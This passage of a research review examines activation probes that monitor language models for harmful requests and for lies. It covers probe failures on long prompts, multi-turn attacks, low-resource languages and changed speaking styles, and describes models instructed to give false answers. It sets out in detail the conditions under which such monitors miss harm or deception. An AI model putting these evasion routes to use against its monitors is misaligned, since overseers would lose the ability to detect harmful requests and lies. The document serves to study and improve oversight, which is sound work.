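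The probe's position may also have contributed. *Before the Last Token* (2026) studied jailbreaks that a probe on the final token misses. In three models, only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the direction that distinguishes these jailbreaks lay in the part of activation space that the probe used. Between 11.5% and 33.7% lay in the space of the main patterns of variation across all the prompt's tokens. Other tokens in the prompt can therefore carry information that the last token barely reveals.

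But probes on the last token can work well. On the four instruction-tuned models in Llorente-Saguer's study, such a probe caught 90.8% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by testing and put each request in the model's usual chat format, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request. A probe that took the maximum over all tokens of the plain request caught 81.3% on the same models. Using the last token therefore can't be the only reason Wang and colleagues' probes did poorly.

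### Prompts that share their alarming words

Wang and colleagues' XSTest result shows that alarming words can trigger a probe, but not whether a probe could learn to ignore them. Tsatsos tested this by training probes on both the harmless and the harmful prompts in XSTest. The 200 harmful prompts use the same alarming words as the harmless ones, so a probe that flags the word "kill" would flag both the question about killing a Python process and its counterpart about killing a person.

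Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each type of harmless prompt in the same group as its harmful counterpart. Tsatsos trained the probes on seven groups and tested whether they could separate harmful from harmless prompts in the eighth. The probes' input was the average activation over the last eight tokens, at a layer chosen without using the test group.

The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, depending on the model. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached 0.728. One that counted words reached 0.679, and prompt length alone scored 0.508, barely above chance. The probes beat the best text-only classifier on all eight groups in all four model families. Keyword matching can't account for this result, because the probes separated harmful from harmless uses of similar words in types of prompt that they had not seen in training.

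The probes also kept working on successor models, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated. To find out whether this rotation was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most of these directions rotated by similar amounts in the successors that developers had trained on another model's reasoning, so the safety direction's rotation was not unusual in those models.

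However, successful transfer to a new model doesn't show that a probe responds to harm. A base model and its successor probably both represent how alarming a text sounds, so a probe that relied on tone could transfer just as well.

The results on OR-Bench suggest that tone does matter. This dataset has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 harmful prompts, but the harmless prompts are not paired with matching harmful ones. The probes separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. They outperformed the classifier by 0.20 for one model and by 0.03 to 0.11 for the other three.

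At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The same probe can therefore look almost perfect or rather poor, depending on which benign requests a test includes. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the benchmark's labels, which came from its own moderation process.

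### Surface cues and meaning

Together, the two studies indicate that harmfulness probes can use both surface cues and meaning, and that the training data affects how much they use each. The probes separated the XSTest groups too well to have been recognising only alarming words. However, they also flagged many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and their classifications changed when GPT-4o changed only the phrasing, so they were not responding only to harm.

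This is a weaker conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues draw. Vocabulary and phrasing were enough to classify their training data, so their probes didn't need to learn anything else. In XSTest, alarming words aren't a reliable sign of harm, so Tsatsos's probes had to learn something else. Training data is the most likely reason for the difference, but the two studies also differ in their layers, pooling rules and measures of success, so comparing them can't prove it.

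Mishra and colleagues ran a more controlled test, varying the number of training examples across 15 models. They also tested harmful requests with new wording, including slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and jailbreak wrappers, which Wang and colleagues had not done. The benign test prompts included harmless requests in similar wrappers and others with one or two words changed to sound alarming, such as a request for synonyms to "murder" in the opening of an essay.

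On familiar data, all the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded requests, linear probes trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign examples reached a median of only 0.809. A classifier trained on counts of words and word pairs in the same examples reached 0.75. A text classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are vectors a separate small model produces to summarise a text, reached 0.794. The probes therefore had only a modest advantage over word counts, and most of it disappeared against a text classifier that could represent some meaning.

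More training data made some monitors less sensitive to wording. One of them, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the average harmful and the average benign activations. Slang, misspellings and similar changes reduced its AUROC by 0.08 when it had 100 harmful and 100 benign examples, but by only 0.02 when it had 2,000 of each. Persuasive arguments still reduced its AUROC in all 15 models. The linear probes with 2,000 examples of each had no such loss. Their AUROC on these requests was 0.11 higher than that of the comparable embedding classifier, so the activations provided information that the classifier hadn't learned from the text.

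False alarms were harder to remove. The larger training sets contained many harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the linear probes learned to rank these below most harmful requests. But when the researchers chose a threshold to suit these requests, the probes flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models themselves refused only 4%. For example, a probe flagged a question about Stephen Hawking's most important contributions to science that was placed inside a fictitious system upgrade. Training had made the probes less sensitive to alarming words, but the wrapper still raised their harmfulness scores.

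## What happens to harmfulness probes on long, multi-turn or foreign-language input?

Most of the prompts in the previous section were short, in English and sent as single messages. Users also paste in whole codebases, build up to a request over several messages, or write in Swahili. Some of these differences barely affect a probe, but others make it miss nearly every harmful request.

### Probes trained on short prompts

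The most detailed evidence on length comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The paper's breakdown of the training data lists 3,175 texts: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 conversations that turn into attacks. The attack prompts classed as short could run to almost 10,000 tokens. According to an overview in the paper, training also included benign questions about security, but the breakdown gives no number for them.

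The researchers set each probe's threshold on other short texts. They chose the value that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack:

$$\frac{50 \times \text{false-positive rate} + 5 \times \text{miss rate}}{55}$$

They also trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on these texts. For most designs, long prompts therefore did not affect the weights, the threshold or the choice of run.

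The long test prompts were close to Gemini's input limit. The researchers made the benign ones by adding open-source code before or after real coding requests, until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just ahead of the last block. They left out long attacks built on requests that also appeared in the training data.

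A linear probe that averages across tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the average, missed 10.0% and 87.9%.

### How length dilutes a score

Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains 20 consecutive harmful tokens that score +4 each, while the rest score −1. The mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 4 + 9{,}980 \times (-1)}{10{,}000} = -0.99$$

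With a threshold of 0, the prompt passes. A 40-token prompt containing the same 20 tokens would have a mean of +1.5 and be flagged. With these scores, the mean is above zero only when harmful tokens make up more than a fifth of the prompt.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because dilution damages the ranking of prompts as well as shifting their scores. A benign prompt in which every token scores −1 has a mean of −1, only 0.01 below the harmful prompt's mean. Real benign prompts differ from each other by much more than that. If the means of both benign and harmful prompts vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.01 gives an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing.

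An attention probe can withstand more dilution, but it still fails if the prompt is long enough. It gives each token a weight of $e^a$, where $a$ is a second learned score, and divides by the sum of the weights. If $a$ is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 403 times as much as an ordinary one. In the prompt of 10,000 tokens, the 20 harmful tokens then get 45% of the total weight, and the pooled score is +1.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they get less than 1%, and the score falls to −0.96.

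In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe missed most of the long attacks and flagged none of the long benign prompts. This contradicts their statement that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

The linear probe might have done better with better training. In a separate test on public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. But poor training can't be the main reason for the failures on long prompts, because the attention probe did well in the separate test and still failed on those prompts.

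### The price of taking a maximum

Dilution disappears if the monitor uses the score of the highest-scoring passage instead of the average over the whole text. In the example above, the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is +4, however much harmless text surrounds the request.

But a longer text also gives a benign prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If a text has $n$ independent windows, and each one wrongly exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

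$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a probe wrongly flags one window in 100,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63% over 100,000 windows and more than 99.9% over 900,000. Keeping that chance at 1% over 900,000 windows would require an error rate of about one in 90 million per window. The false-positive rate still rises with length when windows are not independent, but it should rise more slowly than this because real windows overlap and neighbouring tokens have similar scores.

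Kramár and colleagues also took a trained attention probe and replaced its weighted average with a maximum. The modified probe caught every long attack, but it flagged 44.0% of the long benign prompts, compared with 1.9% of short benign prompts from ordinary traffic.

Much of this increase seems to come from the threshold, which the researchers had set on short prompts. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with missed attacks counting a fifth as much, which raises the threshold for flagging a prompt. The same design then flagged 3.8% of the long benign prompts and missed 2.2% of the long attacks, so its scores separated the two well. However, it missed 24.1% of short attacks, up from 8.4%.

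A developer might therefore do better with a higher threshold for long prompts than for short ones, although the study didn't test this. The increase might not need to be large. If the scores of benign windows follow a bell curve, moving the threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above their average reduces the error rate from one in 100,000 to one in 90 million. The appendix is an imperfect guide, because the change in weighting may also have affected which of the 100 training runs the researchers kept.

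### Repairs for long prompts

The other repairs try to find a short harmful passage without reacting to every odd token. One of them, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had proposed in 2025, keeps a running average of a linear probe's scores and takes its highest value. At each token, the new average is half the token's score plus half the previous average:

$$m_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1}$$

The last four tokens carry 94% of the weight in this average, so it smooths the scores very little. If one token scores +8 after a long run of tokens at −1, the running average jumps to +3.5. This probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but flagged 13.6% of the long benign prompts.

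MultiMax, one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues introduce, first passes each activation through a small neural network, giving a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. It then scores the tokens with several sets of weights, called heads. Each head contributes its highest score, and the probe adds these up:

$$s = \sum_{h} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here $v_h$ contains the weights for head $h$. The heads can select different tokens, so the total may combine high scores from unrelated parts of a long prompt. A probe trained this way missed 0.4% of the long attacks and flagged 7.8% of the long benign prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of those benign prompts. Results for MultiMax designs varied greatly between training runs, so the number of heads may not fully explain the difference.

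The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average of token scores within each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. With equal weights, a lone token scoring +8 among tokens scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.1, below a threshold of 0. The passage of 20 harmful tokens still gives +4. The researchers used this design in their later experiments, including those that combine a probe with a text classifier.

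They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of maximum pooling on its own. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so the resulting design's success on long prompts is weaker evidence that a design can succeed without long data.

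The most direct fix was to train an attention probe on long prompts, which worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for these prompts don't fit in the training processors' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out.

The table shows the error rates, in per cent, with the thresholds from the main experiment.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign conversations flagged |
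|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention, maximum added after training | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 |
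| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |

Three of these probes kept both kinds of error below 5% on long prompts: rolling attention, AlphaEvolve's design and the attention probe trained on long data. The first two took far fewer resources to train, but with the stricter thresholds from the appendix, rolling attention missed 10.0% of the long attacks and AlphaEvolve's design missed 30.3%.

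A probe can rank well overall and still miss most long attacks. The researchers rank the probes by a weighted error across all the test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The plain attention probe had a weighted error of 3.5%, compared with 8.6% for the linear probe with the running average, but it caught only 12% of the long attacks, while the linear probe caught 98%. The ranking makes sense for a developer who can't tolerate false alarms, but it is a poor guide to how easily a harmful request can go undetected in a long document.

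### Conversations that turn harmful gradually

The repairs helped much less with multi-turn conversations. The study's multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that start with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and gradually become malicious. Its benign conversations cover similar topics but never become malicious.

Rolling attention missed 26.3% of these attacks, compared with 35.9% for the plain attention probe. Training the plain probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate only to 29.3%. The probe with the running average missed 5.4%, but it flagged three-quarters of the benign conversations. None of the probes kept both error rates below 20%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, was narrowly below 20% on both, missing 13.5% of the attacks and flagging 19.7% of the benign conversations. These conversations are evidently hard to classify from the text as well.

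The false-positive rates are rough estimates. Each is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test included only 61 benign conversations. A difference of five percentage points between two probes may therefore represent only three conversations.

One likely reason for the misses is the training data, since only 41 of the 3,175 listed texts were multi-turn attacks. Another is that the harm in a conversation may not be concentrated in any one passage. A question about how a company stores its passwords may be innocent on its own but not after four earlier messages about breaking into that company. Attention gathers information from the preceding text, so the activations of the last message can reflect those earlier messages. A ten-token window can therefore contain evidence from outside it, but a probe can use that evidence only if it has learned to recognise it. Maximum pooling helps find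 a harmful passage but doesn't help the probe recognise it as harmful. The study doesn't test these two explanations separately.

### A milder shift, from synthetic to real text

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes can still work on inputs quite different from their training data. They used about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o to train probes to detect high-stakes conversations, then tested them on six outside datasets, which included medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. The mean AUROC on these datasets was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic texts.

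The training data had more variety than the pairs of datasets described in the previous section. GPT-4o wrote pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then a text for each situation, keeping the two as similar as possible. The researchers varied the length, tone, style and language, and removed texts in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label too easily. This only partly worked, because a classifier based on word counts still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. But the probe far outperformed a similar classifier on the outside datasets, so it must have learned more than the vocabulary.

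The change in length was much smaller than in the Gemini study. The synthetic texts averaged 99 tokens, and the longest outside datasets averaged about 800. Signs of a conversation's stakes also tend to appear throughout the text, so length dilutes them less than it dilutes a single request surrounded by code. If 40% of the tokens score +4 and the rest −1, the mean is +1 whether the text has 100 tokens or a million. The researchers did find a small case of dilution in their handwritten prompts. One prompt asked for a Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, and combining the two requests lowered the score.

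By contrast, the size of the change in vocabulary poorly predicted how much the probe's performance fell. McKenzie and colleagues measured this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of texts use each token at the same rate and grows as the rates diverge. The divergence was 0.82 for the Aya Redteaming dataset, a collection of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and 1.77 for Anthropic's collection of conversations with harmful requests. Yet the probe did worse on the Aya prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.90 against 0.95.

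Many of the Aya prompts depend on cultural knowledge, and when two of the researchers labelled the same prompts, they agreed on whether the stakes were high in only 58% of cases. Some of the probe's errors on this dataset may therefore reflect doubtful labels. In the dataset about software tools, the probe missed many high-stakes cases because the conversation lacked context. For instance, looking up a share price is routine for most users but can be high-stakes when a trading company relies on the answer, and the conversation may not mention how the company will use it.

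The test was easier than real use in two ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training texts and the test texts, so a probe could do well by learning what GPT-4o tends to label as high-stakes. The researchers also discarded texts that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, whereas a deployed monitor has to score every input.

Training the probe further on just 32 labelled examples from the new source improved its AUROC, and with more examples it outperformed the best language model tested as a detector. Developers can fix a shift this way only if they know about it and can collect examples.

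### Languages absent from training

McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data contained English, French, German and Hindi. Training the probe on one of these languages and testing it on another didn't change accuracy significantly. In a five-week student project, Wiryadi (2026) tested the same kind of probe on Indonesian, which was absent from the training data. Translating the outside datasets into Indonesian lowered the mean AUROC from 0.905 to 0.896 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.897 to 0.887 for Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic to real text caused a much larger loss, of 6% to 13%.

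A language shift can have a larger effect than this. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained harmfulness probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They did this once with harmful AdvBench prompts and ordinary Alpaca instructions, and once with XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts use similar alarming words. The table gives the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages.

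| Language | AdvBench against Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On AdvBench and Alpaca, the probe seems to work in every language. On XSTest, it still works in French but is close to chance in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.547 for Amharic on XSTest.

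AdvBench and Alpaca prompts probably give a probe more clues than XSTest prompts do. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, tone and typical length, so a probe can lose several of these clues in translation and still separate them. In XSTest, whether a prompt is harmful may depend on whether it asks about killing a person or a computer process. If the model's activations for Amharic don't capture that difference clearly, or encode it in another direction, the probe has few other clues. Wiryadi's mild result is consistent with this, since many words in a conversation usually indicate its stakes, and the benign texts weren't written to resemble the high-stakes ones.

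Poor translation could produce the same pattern, because one wrong word can turn a harmful XSTest prompt into a harmless one. Balani and Panda checked for this by translating the prompts back into English and measuring how many short sequences of letters matched the original. Amharic had the lowest score, at 55.5 out of 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. This difference makes bad translation less likely to be the full explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because the measure gives a mistake in the decisive word no more weight than a mistake elsewhere.

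Another possible cause is how the model splits words into tokens. Telugu needed about eight tokens for each word of the English original, and Mandarin about one. Probes tended to lose more on languages that needed more tokens per word, but on Qwen, Hindi needed slightly more than Amharic and the loss was only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate this effect from that of how much text in each language the model was trained on.

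The good results may also be too optimistic, because the probe's training data included the English version of every prompt that it later scored in translation. The near-perfect AUROC for French therefore shows that the model's activations for a French prompt are similar to those for the same prompt in English, not that the probe can judge a new French prompt. Even in English, Tsatsos's probes did noticeably worse than this on types of XSTest prompt that they hadn't seen. The paper also describes the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests, but this is probably a slip, since the numbers match the dataset's usual division into 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

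*Minionese* (2026), another benchmark, also reports that linear probes on three models separated harmful from harmless prompts well in widely used languages, but less well in languages with the least training data. The separation did not recover in later layers.

Resetting a probe's threshold for a new language helps only if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Balani and Panda describe an earlier study of 23 languages by Aziz and colleagues, in which the models refused far fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data, although a harmfulness probe still ranked the requests well. Resetting a threshold with a few examples from each language recovered much of the lost refusal rate. But the harmless prompts in that study were easy to tell from the harmful ones. On the XSTest prompts in Amharic, the ranking is close to chance, so a new threshold would achieve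 almost nothing. A probe trained on Amharic examples might do better, but Balani and Panda trained only on English, so their experiment doesn't show whether the activations lack information about harmfulness or encode it differently.

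## Why do deception probes fail when the style or the kind of lie changes?

Deception is harder to probe for than harmfulness, because a lie can have exactly the same words as an honest mistake. Even so, the early probes that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) had an AUROC of 0.999, according to Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026).

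One of these probes was trained on true scientific statements. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that each statement appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe was trained to identify the instruction from the statement's activations. Because the statement's words were identical in both cases, the probe couldn't rely on vocabulary. But the training data therefore contained no false statements, only activations from the same true statements under two different instructions. Another probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

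Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. But the monitor averages the token scores of each answer, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages over ordinary answers. With the correction, recall on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

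The drop in recall implies that the original threshold was too low, and short answers could be the reason. Suppose 95 of 100 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, nearly all of which score below 0, and the other five have three tokens each, all scoring +2. The short answers contain only 15 of the 19,015 tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores stays near 0. A threshold there flags all five short answers, which raises the false-positive rate from the intended 1% to 5% but doesn't affect the AUROC.

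### Eight speaking styles

Kumar tested how well such probes survive a change of style, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,000 honest and 1,000 deliberately false answers to factual questions, with a system prompt telling the model which kind to give. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the answer's last token, taken from the best-performing layer. On held-out questions, it had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

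For the style test, Kumar kept the instruction to answer honestly or falsely and added a sentence to the system prompt asking the model to speak in a certain style, such as that of a pirate or a five-year-old child. Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples, and the styles were not chosen to fool the probe. The table gives the AUROC for five of them.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
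|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added style | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the 27B model, the probe did no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, so that the style changes more of whatever the probe relied on. But the 1B model often followed those instructions poorly, and its probe still did worse than the 4B model's, so this can't be the whole explanation.

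Lies generally aren't harder to detect in larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, including a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, on 31 models, using 64 prompts that induce lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers that pass, so guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.74 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.81 on Gemma 3 27B, although these two models rank in the opposite order on Kumar's style test.

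### How much does training on varied styles repair?

Kumar proposes fixing this by training the probe on more than one style. Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus answers in four styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic), then tested them on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). Mean AUROC on the test styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came entirely from narrow training data.

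But most of the recovery occurred even without the extra styles. The second experiment's comparison probe, which did not include them, did far better than the probe in the first experiment. The table gives the mean AUROC over the same four test styles.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no styles in training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no styles in training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
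| Second experiment, four styles in training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, Kumar attributes the difference between the first two rows to the probe's layer, which was 27 in the first experiment and 34 in the second. If so, moving the probe seven layers produced almost nine-tenths of the improvement. Kumar does not explain the similar increase in the 4B model, where the AUROC for the robotic style rose from 0.542 to 0.993 with the same training data.

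A developer couldn't have known from the clean test which layer to choose, because AUROC on clean data was above 0.996 at every layer after the first 30% in each model. Layers with similar clean scores can evidently differ greatly once the style changes, so a developer needs styled examples to choose a layer, even if the probe never trains on them.

Adding the styles still helped, reducing the share of wrongly ordered pairs at 27B from 7.9% to 1.7%. However, the comparison probe already ranked childlike and slang answers almost perfectly, so the gain came mainly from the other two test styles. Shakespearean English has something in common with the poetic and formal styles in the training data, and its AUROC rose to at least 0.993. Sarcasm, which has no obvious counterpart in those data, reached only 0.937 at 4B and 0.932 at 27B. The experiment is good evidence that varied training data helps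 with related styles, but weaker evidence that it helps with very different ones.

### From one kind of deception to another

Kumar had two other datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. One contains role-play in which a character has to deceive someone, and the other contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Probes trained on either one did well on new examples from the same dataset, but mostly failed on the others. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

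| Training data | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means that in 85.3% of pairs, the honest answer gets the higher deception score. A monitor using this probe would tend to flag honest answers and pass deceptive ones. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.853 on contradicted beliefs, but reduce it to about zero on the dataset the probe came from.

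Such a reversal can happen when a probe gives weight to a cue that is higher for lies in the training data but lower for lies in the new data. Suppose that lying raises one component of the activation by 2, and that the lies in the training data also raise a second component by 2. A probe with weights (1, 1) then scores those lies 4 points higher than honest answers. If the lies in a new dataset lower the second component by 3, the probe scores them 1 point lower than honest answers, even though they still raise the first component by 2.

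The probes in the table use the best layer for their training data, which may not suit the other datasets. Kumar therefore retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the best layer for each test dataset, but mean AUROC across datasets fell by 0.048 at 12B and 0.028 at 27B. The six cross-dataset results above average 0.418, while the starting average in the layer comparison is 0.602 for what should be the same tests. The size of the failure is therefore uncertain, but both averages are far below the near-perfect scores within each dataset.

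### Four hypotheses about the form of the signal

Kumar also tested four ideas about how a model might represent deception: as one direction in activation space, as a subspace of several directions, as a cone, or not at all, in which case probes would be detecting the model's uncertainty instead.

The transfer results contradict the idea that every kind of deception shares one direction, since a probe trained on one kind should then work on the rest. Kumar also argues that one direction isn't enough even within a dataset, because a probe on the top principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, compared with at least 0.908 for the top five components.

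This second argument doesn't work. A linear probe on $k$ components $u_1, \dots, u_k$ has the score

$$a_1(u_1 \cdot h) + \dots + a_k(u_k \cdot h) + b = (a_1u_1 + \dots + a_ku_k) \cdot h + b$$

which is again a weighted sum along a single direction. Kumar's full linear probe also uses one direction and scores at least 0.998. The result shows only that the direction that best separates lies from honest answers isn't the one along which activations vary most.

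Kumar looked for a set of shared directions by subtracting the activation of each honest answer from that of the matching deceptive one. Kumar then checked whether these differences vary more along their main directions than they do after their signs are randomly changed. No direction passed this test in any dataset, and Kumar concludes that the signal consists of many weak features that don't form a clear subspace.

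The test could hardly have had any other result, assuming that each change of sign reverses a whole difference vector $d$. The variance along a direction $u$ is

$$\text{mean}\big[(u \cdot d)^2\big] - \big(\text{mean}[u \cdot d]\big)^2$$

Reversing the sign of $d$ leaves the first term unchanged. If deception shifts activations in a shared direction, the real differences have a large mean along it, which the second term subtracts. Random signs bring that mean close to zero, so the randomised data has more variance than the real data. A strong shared direction therefore makes the test less likely to find anything. Consistent with this, Kumar reports no ratio of real to randomised variance above 1.

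In a cone, unlike a subspace, moving one way along a direction indicates deception, but moving the opposite way means nothing in particular. Kumar's tests for this asymmetry were inconclusive because they needed a subspace to start from.

**Uncertainty.** A model might be less certain of its next word when it lies, and a probe could detect that instead of the lie. Kumar measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its predictions over more words. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between entropy and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value. Removing everything related to entropy from the activations lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. This result, the clearest of the four, rules out entropy as the main signal in these datasets.

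### The lie or the instruction to lie

Many of the answers that Kumar labels deceptive aren't false. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of them contain the correct answer, although the system prompt asked for a false one. For example, when the 4B model was told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, it described the beaver. The check for correct answers only searches the text for the expected wording, so it counts a reply that says "World War II" as a successful lie if the expected answer is "WWII".

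The probes gave almost the same scores to examples in which the model had lied and those in which it had given the correct answer. At 4B, AUROC was 0.998 for the lies and 0.999 for the correct answers. At 27B, it was 1.000 and 0.998. The probes therefore seem to detect that the model has been instructed to lie, whether or not it does so. Kumar suggests that this could still help detect an intention to deceive, but the probes may only be recognising the prompt.

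Two other results favour the simpler explanation. AUROC was already above 0.98 in the early layers, where Kumar suspects that the system prompt affects the activations directly. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, which Kumar takes as evidence that models represent deception in ways that the surface text doesn't show. But the last token's activation also contains information from the system prompt, which is where the honest and deceptive examples differ.

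Von Klinski and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the answer. They gave three models system prompts for 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected false answers in character and true answers from the ordinary assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even when it fit the character. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt, so the prompt could no longer be used to tell which answer was false.

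The researchers also looked for other cues the probes might have learned. In one test, a user asks for a sum and wants the result in square brackets. The test compares a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a false answer in square brackets. A probe that has learned to associate truth with following instructions will classify the correct answer as false and the false answer as true. The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

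| Probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | False answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe of von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activation at the yes or no it gives when asked whether it has just lied. The probe distinguishes false answers from true ones well when their prompts differ, but does worse than chance when the prompt is the same. DolusChat still works in that case because its training data paired true and false answers under the same prompt. That pairing removed one misleading cue but left another, because the true answers always repeated information from the prompt. This may be why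 DolusChat did worst of all on the bracket test.

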